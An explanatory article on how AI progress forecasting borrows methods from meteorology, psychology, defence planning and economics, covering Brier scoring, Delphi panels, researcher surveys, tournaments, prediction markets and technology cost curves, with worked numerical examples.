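# Does AI progress forecasting use methods from other fields?

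## What do AI forecasters predict, and what can they borrow?

AI progress forecasting estimates what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and how much society will change as a result. Forecasters include AI researchers, economists, and generalists with strong records in forecasting contests. Some question panels of experts or run tournaments. Others extend trend lines for computing power, count how often comparable events have happened, or build models of economic growth. Psychologists, meteorologists, economists and engineers developed most of these techniques for other purposes, and a technique that works well for predicting rain or the price of solar panels may not work for AI.

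### Capability, deployment and effect

Much of the public discussion is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. A date for AGI can refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three. A *capability* exists once one system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. *Deployment* comes when people use the capability widely, in products or in their daily work. The *effect on society* begins when productivity, employment, national security or relations between states measurably change.

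In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on employment until 2045. Both forecasts could come true if a laboratory finished such a system in 2030 and employers needed until 2045 to reorganise work around it. Computer scientists tend to forecast the capability and economists its effect, so the two professions can easily misunderstand each other.

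The same gap appears within a single group of people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) to assign probabilities to three scenarios for 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents were told to judge what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it. On average, economists gave a 61.4 percent probability to moderate or rapid progress. The median economist nevertheless expected US economic growth of about 2.5 percent a year, not far above the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0 percent. Their reasons included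 slow adoption, an ageing population and the history of earlier technologies.

Sorting forecasts by target does not resolve every disagreement, because experts forecasting the same thing can still disagree. Karger and colleagues broke down the differences among experts' long-run economic forecasts and traced most of them to beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less to beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

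The three events also don't have to arrive in a fixed order, because each depends on where the forecaster sets the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert forecast for this was 2050. The same panel gave an average probability of 70 percent that by 2040 AI would matter to society at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity. These experts evidently expect AI to have large effects before it meets the survey's definition of AGI.

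Other forecasters choose a nearer and narrower target. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading AI company would keep using for coding even if that meant dismissing its human software engineers. This milestone is a capability inside one firm, whereas *transformative AI* is defined by its effect. The term means AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, however the system performs on tests. Because these milestones differ, a predicted date for one can't be used as a predicted date for another.

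### Stating and scoring a forecast

A *distributional forecast* gives probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single value. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, the experts' median answers gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. All three figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. This is approximate because it combines medians from different questions. Summarizing the forecast as "experts say 2050" leaves out the wide spread and the condition.

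A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right or wrong, because even an event with a 30 percent chance happens fairly often. Forecasters therefore check the *calibration* of many forecasts together, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them should happen.

The most common single measure of accuracy came from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a scoring system that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed, and he proposed one in a three-page article, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, the usual modern form of the *Brier score* is

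B = [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (pₙ − xₙ)²] / n

where p is the stated probability, x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. Suppose that a forecaster answers three questions about AI:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model pass a given test this year? | 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will a company release its next model by June? | 0.7 | No (0) | 0.49 |
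| Will a new law take effect by December? | 0.2 | No (0) | 0.04 |

The errors add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.18. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a person who answers 50 percent to every question gets 0.25. Brier's original version counts the errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the score and makes the range 0 to 2.

Because the errors are squared, reporting any probability other than the one you believe makes your expected score worse. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 percent chance, and says so, has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. Rounding up to certainty raises the expected score to 0.30, because the occasional complete miss is penalized so heavily.

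A score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's illustration, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42. Meteorologists call this advantage over a simple reference forecast *skill*. Calibration alone is not enough, because the constant 30 percent forecast is perfectly calibrated for those ten occasions but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also needs a tendency to give probabilities well away from the average, which the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body linked to the World Meteorological Organization, calls sharpness. Sharp forecasts that are not calibrated are overconfident, as in a series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, where rain followed only half of those that had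 put its chance at 80 percent or more.

*Hindcasting* lets forecasters test a method without waiting for outcomes. They apply the method using only the data available at a past date, then compare the result with what happened next. For instance, a trend line fitted to figures up to 2016 yields ten years of predictions that anyone can check in 2026. The weakness of such tests is leakage, which occurs when knowledge from after the chosen date affects the test. A researcher may pick a series because it is already known to have stayed smooth, and a language model's training data may contain the answers. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, an overview of AI systems as forecasters, cites leakage as a reason to distrust published results in which language models beat superforecasters on questions with known answers.

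### The inside and outside views

Forecasters also differ in where they start. Someone who takes the *inside view* of a project works from its plan, the parts still to build and the obstacles they can foresee. Someone who takes the *outside view* looks at how a set of similar cases, called the *reference class*, turned out, and uses the average and spread of those outcomes. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) traces the idea to 1979 work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed it to correct planners' optimism.

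Kahneman's favourite illustration of the outside view came from his own team, which was writing a school curriculum. The members, including an expert on curricula, estimated how long the work would take. Someone then asked the expert how similar teams had fared, and his answer was far grimmer than the estimate he had just given. He had known this history but had not used it. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman attributed the striking accuracy of the second forecast to luck, but he argued that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies if the reference class is well chosen.

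AI forecasters use the two terms a little more broadly. In a January 2023 literature review, the research group Epoch AI classified models as inside-view if they use detailed data on computing power and algorithms, and as outside-view if they rely on broad historical frequencies. The inside-view model that Epoch AI's staff trusted most had a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, while their preferred outside-view model had a median beyond 2100. Both estimates are now old. The outside-view estimate is later because it draws on a history in which nobody has yet built transformative AI.

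The hard part of applying the outside view to AI is finding the reference class. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) strongly favours the outside view for planning but concedes that it may miss extreme, unprecedented outcomes. It still recommends the outside view for unusual projects, where planners have little else to restrain their optimism. People will give that recommendation more weight than the concession if they regard advanced AI as one more technology, and less if they regard it as unprecedented.

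### Three kinds of borrowing

A forecaster can take a procedure, a body of evidence or a standard of validation from another field, and each needs its own justification.

Forecasters can borrow a procedure, such as a survey technique or a rule for averaging many people's answers, without assuming that AI resembles anything else. They still have to make assumptions about the people or data that go into it. For example, averaging improves a group's forecast when individual errors partly cancel, and they will not cancel if everyone in the group has learned about AI from the same few sources.

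Borrowing evidence from another field requires more justification than borrowing a method. Cost records for solar panels or computer chips, however good, are useful for forecasting AI only if AI develops in a similar way, and forecasters have to defend that claim.

Forecasters who follow a standard of validation state their predictions in advance, score all of them and compare the scores with a simple baseline. The meteorologists' working group likens a forecast to an experiment, which isn't finished until the result is known. A scoring formula is much easier to adopt than this practice. Brier's colleagues tested his score on rain forecasts for six-hour periods, so they had plenty of results within a few months. A forecast of AGI by 2050 produces one result, possibly after decades. AI forecasters can score themselves on short-range questions in the meantime, but a good record on those is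 only indirect evidence about their long-range forecasts.

The table pairs the main methods of AI forecasting with the fields from which they came.

| Method in AI forecasting | Field of origin | Mainly a loan of |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Survey research and psychology | Procedure |
| Repeated anonymous expert panels (Delphi) | Defence planning | Procedure |
| Forecasting tournaments | Psychology and intelligence analysis | Procedure, validation |
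| Prediction markets | Economics | Procedure |
| Probability scoring | Meteorology | Validation |
| Hardware and cost trends | Engineering and innovation economics | Evidence |
| Ability scores computed from many tests | Educational testing | Procedure |
| Comparisons with the brain's computation | Neuroscience | Evidence |
| Base rates from history | Probability theory and economic history | Procedure, evidence |
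| Growth models | Macroeconomics | Procedure, evidence |
| Scenarios | Military and corporate planning | Procedure |
| Equations linking computing power to model error | Machine learning itself | Nothing specific |

Although AI forecasting draws on many fields, the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues finds that it relies heavily on a narrow set of methods and disciplines. Computer scientists dominate it, and the review recommends bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems. A few models built around computing power have shaped expectations. Most came from one person or a small team, and outsiders have seldom tried to reproduce them. Several forecasts may therefore agree because they share an assumption. This narrowness is compatible with the table, since a computer scientist can use an economist's equation without having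 an economist check the work.

The finding is a judgement by people who know the field, not the result of counting papers or authors. Sarma and colleagues say that their paper is not a systematic review and that language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. One exception to the pattern is the study by Karger and colleagues. Economists from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago helped to write it, and economists were one of the main groups surveyed. But surveys are among the oldest methods in AI forecasting.

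## What comes from research on human judgement?

When experts meet to agree on a forecast, a confident speaker can persuade the others with a weak argument, people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public, and doubters move towards the majority view. Researchers at RAND started working on these problems in the late 1940s, and psychologists returned to them in the forecasting tournaments of the 2010s. AI forecasters have adopted procedures from both periods, along with the scenarios and war games that military planners use when they have no trustworthy probabilities.

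### The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, describes three basic features. Opinions are anonymous. The organisers control the feedback, which is usually statistical. The group's result is also a statistic, such as the median, so nobody has to sign a joint statement. In the original RAND study, the experts estimated bomb requirements, and a chart on the research-methods site Sustainability Methods shows their estimates converging.

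RAND later tried the method on long-range questions about technology and society. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe six panels on subjects such as automation, space and war. Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and half of those worked for RAND or advised it. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs worked like this:

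1. The experts listed inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. The organisers reduced the replies to 49 items.
2. For each item, every expert spread probabilities over a series of future periods. From these the organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance, and then the median and the middle half of those years.
3. The organisers announced the items on which the panel broadly agreed, such as reliable weather forecasts (median 1975), and invited objections. They asked again about many of the others, sometimes in clearer words, and asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain themselves.
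4. The organisers circulated the majority view with the minority's reasons, and the experts gave their final dates.

One item was the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change specific features of personality. The panel's answers moved a long way:

| Questionnaire | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| Third | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
| Fourth | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

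The median date moved 67 years earlier in about four months. Before the last round, the experts had read a minority's argument that the date would be late because research had barely begun and the public would resist, but the median still moved earlier. Gordon and Helmer could only guess at the causes, because they had reworded the question and the panel's membership had changed. The procedure also favours agreement. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organisers ask people whose answers fall outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them, while everyone else can leave theirs unchanged.

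Convergence is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Dalkey found that accuracy rose from round to round when researchers could check the answers, but RAND's experiments at the time concentrated on easily verified facts. Someone in such a group may know all or part of the answer, and feedback can spread that knowledge, whereas no one on a forecasting panel knows when something will be invented. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critical review that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

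RAND's automation panel was already forecasting AI, including a machine that could read standard IQ tests in English and score above 150. More recently, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used Delphi in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) to decide what AI forecasters should study. They invited 32 people, most of them with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 answered four open questions about the field. The organisers grouped the answers and sent them back for comment. Twelve participants then rated each proposed research question and method from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

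Participants gave the highest average importance, 4.62, to the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress. Among the methods, combinations of statistics and judgement scored highest, at 4.52. Extrapolation scored 4.07, Delphi 3.69, prediction markets 3.18 and forecasting tournaments 2.99. At most nine people rated any one method, and their ratings typically varied by about a point, so small gaps mean little. Participants rated everything only once, so they couldn't revise their scores after seeing the group's, the step that distinguishes Delphi from an ordinary questionnaire.

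Researchers can check whether Delphi improves AI forecasts only on questions that will be answered soon, such as next year's test scores. A panel that forecasts when a machine will be able to do every job gets the same slow feedback as RAND's panels did in 1964.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys omit the rounds and feedback but reach many more respondents. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran similar surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which went to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21 percent) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals.

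Each respondent gave three points for a milestone, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to get a probability for every future year. They then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

Grace and colleagues asked for pairs of years and probabilities in two ways. Half of the respondents named the years by which they would give a milestone a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For "high-level machine intelligence", the people who named years reached an even chance after 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities. Respondents were split at random, so the form of the question must account for nearly all of that difference. Nobody knows which form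 is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

The choice of milestone made an even larger difference. "High-level machine intelligence" means that machines without human help can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could do the same for every *occupation*. For both milestones, respondents were to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later.

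If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be much later than the first. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they mention several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before dating full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about difficult cases may have pushed their dates back.
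- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does.
- Some people may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

Whatever the reason, researchers evidently come up with a date when asked rather than reporting one they had already settled on, and the wording of the question affects their answer. Quoting either date alone gives a false impression of what the profession believes.

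Comparisons over time are safer if the wording stays the same. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Framing can't explain that shift, because even the half of the 2023 respondents whose framing produced later dates expected a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample. Respondents' opinions had changed, but that doesn't prove their judgement had improved.

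Survey results also depend on who answers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an online survey that readers can choose to take, in which the forecasters' median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Events since 2023 and the narrower focus on cognitive work may explain part of the difference from 2047, but people who seek out an AI forecasting survey are not a random sample.

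AI Impacts repeats its survey questions, which is a strength, but checking whether the forecasts came true is harder. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as coding a payment-processing website from scratch, and counted a task as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories *could* achieve it within a year if it chose to. An outsider can't easily tell what a laboratory could have done but didn't. The respondents are experts in AI research, as Grace and colleagues point out, and may have little practice in forecasting.

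### Forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for people who forecast well, whatever their profession. From 2011 to 2015, his Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events, such as a leader losing office by a given date, and revised their estimates as news came in. Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe the project in *Superforecasting* (2015).

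For *selection*, the organisers computed Brier scores as questions closed and, at the end of each year, picked the most accurate 2 percent as superforecasters. If luck alone had explained their scores, most would have fallen back towards the average the following year, but about 70 percent kept their rank. *Training*, a tutorial of about an hour on probability, base rates and common biases, improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent over a year. The project also put people into *teams*, where they shared information and criticised one another's reasoning. Teams were more accurate than people working alone.

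To *combine* the forecasts, the project averaged them, with more weight on recent forecasts and on people with good records, and then pushed the average away from 50 percent. A common formula for that last step is

p* = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

where p is the average probability and a is a number above 1 that past questions help to set. If a is 2, an average of 70 percent becomes 84 percent. The adjustment makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Each of them is cautious because they know only a part, and the group as a whole has reason to be more confident. If they have all read the same reports, the adjustment creates confidence out of nothing.

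IARPA dropped the competing university teams after two years because the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead of them. But nearly all the forecasting questions closed between one month and one year after they opened. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead.

The tournament conditions hold for questions about next year's AI test scores, product releases or company revenues, which close quickly, have checkable answers and recur, but not for questions about AGI. Forecasting skill in one subject also may not transfer fully to another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI progress even more than other participants did.

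### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a tournament that anyone can enter. Users give a probability or a range of dates, which they can change at any time. The site combines their forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and scores them when the question closes. For years, users have forecast when AGI will arrive, using written criteria for "weak" and "strong" versions. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait fell from about fifty years to about five, even under criteria that include robotics.

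In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as one dollar, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 percent, since anyone who believes the chance is 50 percent expects to gain 20 cents by buying. Traders with relevant information therefore have a reason to trade on it, and their trades move the price.

This mechanism weakens over long periods. If other investments return 5 percent a year, a dollar due in 20 years is worth only about 38 cents today. A contract that pays a dollar in 20 years if an event has happened by then should therefore sell for about 23 cents if the event is 60 percent likely, unless the market pays interest on the money it holds. A trader who spots a mistake in the price must also wait years to profit from it.

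Another problem with small markets is that their traders may copy other forecasts. In a play-money market called *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, traders thought the most likely answer was between 5 and 10 percent, a range that includes the 8 percent forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. But the experts' forecast appears on the same page as the market, so the traders may have copied it.

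Writing forecasting questions is hard even for professionals, and people often disagree about how to settle them. Disagreement is nearly certain for questions about AGI, because a list of tests specific enough to settle the question may leave out much of what people mean by the term.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the source of the median AGI date of 2050 discussed earlier, combines a survey with features of a tournament. Its organisers recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel answers new questions every month. The organisers supply background data, state beforehand how they will settle each question, and reward accuracy under scoring rules such as Brier's. They also weight the experts'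 answers so that the sample resembles the group they set out to recruit.

Participants take the work seriously. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Average forecasts were similar across the four professions, but individual experts differed much more. Where experts gave a range of values, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between them and the rest from each person's own uncertainty.

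For its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about near-term progress as well as AGI. Two questions used the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Here it means the length of the software tasks, measured by how many hours they take a skilled human, that an AI completes 80 percent of the time. Another used Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which puts the "technology of the century" mentioned earlier at level 8 and a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, at level 9.

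| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year the time horizon reaches 8 hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026, in hours (median) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| AI's expected level on the Richter scale in 2040 (mean, 2025 survey) | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Same question, 2026 survey | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. Since 2025, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact more than the experts had. The Richter-scale comparison covers only people who answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the rise. That explanation is harder to rule out in the AI Impacts surveys, which draw a largely new sample each time.

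Results have sometimes come in sooner than the panel expected. METR measured a time horizon of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier case. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 33 percent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. After that survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one quarter's set of problems, though scores on later sets may be lower.

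The panel's largest questions still have weak resolution criteria. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists, so an expert who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date than for AGI itself. The report also defines AGI inconsistently, since the main text sets the threshold at performance above the 90th percentile of professionals and a footnote puts it above the best humans.

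In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal shows how much a panel vote can distort an answer. Suppose someone gives "rapid" AI progress a 23 percent chance. They also think a future panel would have a 90 percent chance of calling progress rapid if it had been, and a 20 percent chance if it had not. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent.

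The survey question that prompted this criticism instead asked what *share* of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The institute first reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the experts' probability of rapid progress, and later corrected this. It asked about the panel because that answer can be scored, while people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress has been. That is a fair reason, but the institute could also have asked directly about progress, which would have shown what the experts believe.

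### Scenarios and war games

Scenario planning and war games explore possible futures without trying to estimate their probabilities. RAND analysts wrote scenarios about nuclear war in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell popularized the method in business in the 1970s. Planners start with a decision and list the forces that could affect its outcome. They pick the most important uncertainties, write a consistent story for each of several combinations, and check how their plan would fare in each. For AI, the uncertainties might be whether capabilities improve quickly or slowly and whether employers adopt them quickly or slowly, which gives four stories.

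In their review, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat the threat of an attack. Defence planners prepare without waiting for agreement on the probability of an attack, and they give priority to scenarios that are plausible, serious and neglected. The review also recommends choosing in advance the signs that would prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

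Scenarios chosen for their seriousness are a poor guide to what is likely. Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence has only a 33 percent chance.

In a war game, opposing teams play governments, armies or companies. Each team chooses a move, and an umpire decides what happens and describes the new situation for the next turn. According to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, Olaf Helmer, who ran the 1964 Delphi study with Gordon, valued such games because an intelligent opponent makes specialists think about matters outside their own field. The AI Futures Project drew on war games, among other sources, for its AI 2027 scenario. In the Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, participants rated role-play games very feasible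 (4.38) but gave them one of the lowest scores for importance (2.91).

Both methods can expose gaps in a plan without quick feedback or clear resolution, so they are easier to apply to AI than tournaments are. For the same reason, their results can't be used as forecasts. If eight of ten games end in a race between two countries to build AGI, that does not make a race 80 percent likely, because the umpire's assumptions about how fast AI improves and the roles available to players shaped all ten games.

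## How predictable has progress been in other technologies?

Engineers and economists often forecast a technology from its own records instead of asking experts for a date. They use *performance curves*, which track a technology's cost or performance against time or cumulative production. These records cover transistors, solar panels, dozens of industrial chemicals and beer, and some span decades. Researchers can therefore test a forecasting rule on thousands of past cases with known outcomes, which the organisers of AGI surveys can't do.

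### Moore's law and Wright's law

The generalized form of Moore's law extends Gordon Moore's observation about computer chips to other technologies. Cost falls exponentially with time:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. A value of −0.10 means cost falls by just under 10 percent a year.

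Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed a different rule in 1936. Wright's law replaces time with experience:

p(x) = cx^(−w)

In this formula x is the number of units ever produced, c is a constant, and w sets how quickly cost falls. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For electric vehicle batteries, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports a fall of 28 percent per doubling, which makes w about 0.47. A battery pack that costs $100 today would cost $72 after one doubling of cumulative production and $52 after two.

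Progress depends only on the passage of time under Moore's law, but under Wright's law manufacturers learn by making things, so a government can speed up progress by subsidising demand.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting and measured errors in the logarithm of cost. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law was nearly as accurate, though the gap widened somewhat at long horizons. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. The choice of formula mattered little, because errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

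Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws are hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as x₀e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost that falls exponentially with time, which is Moore's law with μ = −wg. Battery production has grown by about 60 percent a year, so cumulative production doubles roughly every year and a half. A fall of 28 percent per doubling is then the same as a fall of 20 percent a year. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the values of w closely matched Sahal's prediction.

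Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts only when production stops growing at its usual rate. If battery factories held their output constant, each doubling of cumulative production would take longer than the last. Costs would then fall more and more slowly under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's. As long as growth is steady, agreement between the two laws adds little confidence in either forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later compared the two laws and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

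### Evidence from wartime factories

Researchers can't easily tell from peacetime data which law describes the cause of falling costs. Lower prices attract buyers, so falling costs may increase production as well as result from it. When production grows exponentially, experience and time also increase together, so statisticians can't separate their effects.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) avoids both problems by studying US military production during the Second World War. Demand depended mainly on the needs of the war and much less on price. Orders also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so experience did not simply grow in step with time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car fell more or less continuously,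 even while output shrank.

Data on a single product like this can't separate the effect of experience from that of time, since both were still increasing. The researchers therefore collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, cost data on more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. On average, experience and a general time trend each accounted for about half of the fall in costs, though the split varied widely between products. "Experience" here also covers anything that tends to grow with it, such as research or better machinery, so the result does not prove that workers learned on the job.

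If AI followed the same pattern, a slowdown in investment would slow progress without stopping it. But the wartime evidence comes from mass-produced goods, and it isn't obvious what to count for AI in place of finished armoured cars. Forecasters could count models trained, computing power used or questions answered, and each would give a different curve. The same problem arises even with ordinary hardware such as electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. *The structure of technological learning* finds that electrolyser forecasts differ materially depending on whether the forecaster pools experience across designs and regions, even when the assumed learning rate is the same.

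### A random walk with drift

Neither law gives the likely size of a forecast's error. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) set out to predict the size of the errors as well as the cost.

The traditional method draws a straight line through the logarithm of cost and treats any departure from the line as temporary. Nagy and colleagues used it for solar electricity at a time when costs had recently risen above the trend, and their forecast drops abruptly back to the line in its first year. Farmer and Lafond instead use a *random walk with drift*:

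yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures their typical size and is called the technology's *volatility*. Each shock shifts all later costs. If a shortage of silicon makes solar modules 20 percent more expensive, the forecaster starts from the higher price and expects the usual rate of decline from there.

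To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value of y and adds τ times the average change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **New shocks accumulate.** Each future year adds K² to the variance of the error, which comes to K²τ after τ years.
- **The estimated drift is slightly wrong.** An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m. The same mistake enters the forecast every year, so the error grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ², giving K²τ²/m.

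Adding these and dividing by the estimated variance of the shocks, K̂², gives the normalized squared error that the forecaster should expect:

E[(error/K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) corrects for the fact that the forecaster must estimate the volatility too. It equals 2 when m is 5 but only 1.07 when m is 33. A short record also increases the expected error by making the trend less certain. When a five-year trend is extended by ten years, future shocks contribute 10 to the formula and the uncertain drift contributes 10²/5 = 20, so most of the expected error comes from not knowing the trend. With 33 years of data, the drift's contribution falls to 3. Many measures of AI performance are only a few years old.

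### Solar modules, transistors and nuclear power

Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 for solar modules, from 33 yearly changes. A ten-year forecast works like this:

1. The expected change in the logarithm of cost is 10 × −0.10 = −1.0. The median forecast is therefore e^(−1.0), or 37 percent of today's cost.
2. The error term is τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/33 = 13.0. Multiplying by 32/30 gives 13.9.
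3. The typical error in the logarithm is 0.15 × √13.9 = 0.56.
4. One typical error either side of −1.0 gives a range from −1.56 to −0.44, or from 21 to 64 percent of today's cost. The actual cost should fall inside this range about two times in three.

The same calculation gives very different results for the other two technologies:

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Yearly changes | Median cost after ten years (today = 1) | Range |
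|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 33 | 0.37 | 0.21–0.64 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 0.0067 | 0.0028–0.016 |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | 0.22 | 19 | 3.7 | 1.5–9.1 |

Transistor costs are more volatile than solar costs, but they fall so fast that the direction is hardly in doubt. Even at the top of the forecast range, a transistor would cost about one-sixtieth as much after ten years. Nuclear power became more expensive over the period of the data, so the formula projects that its cost will keep rising.

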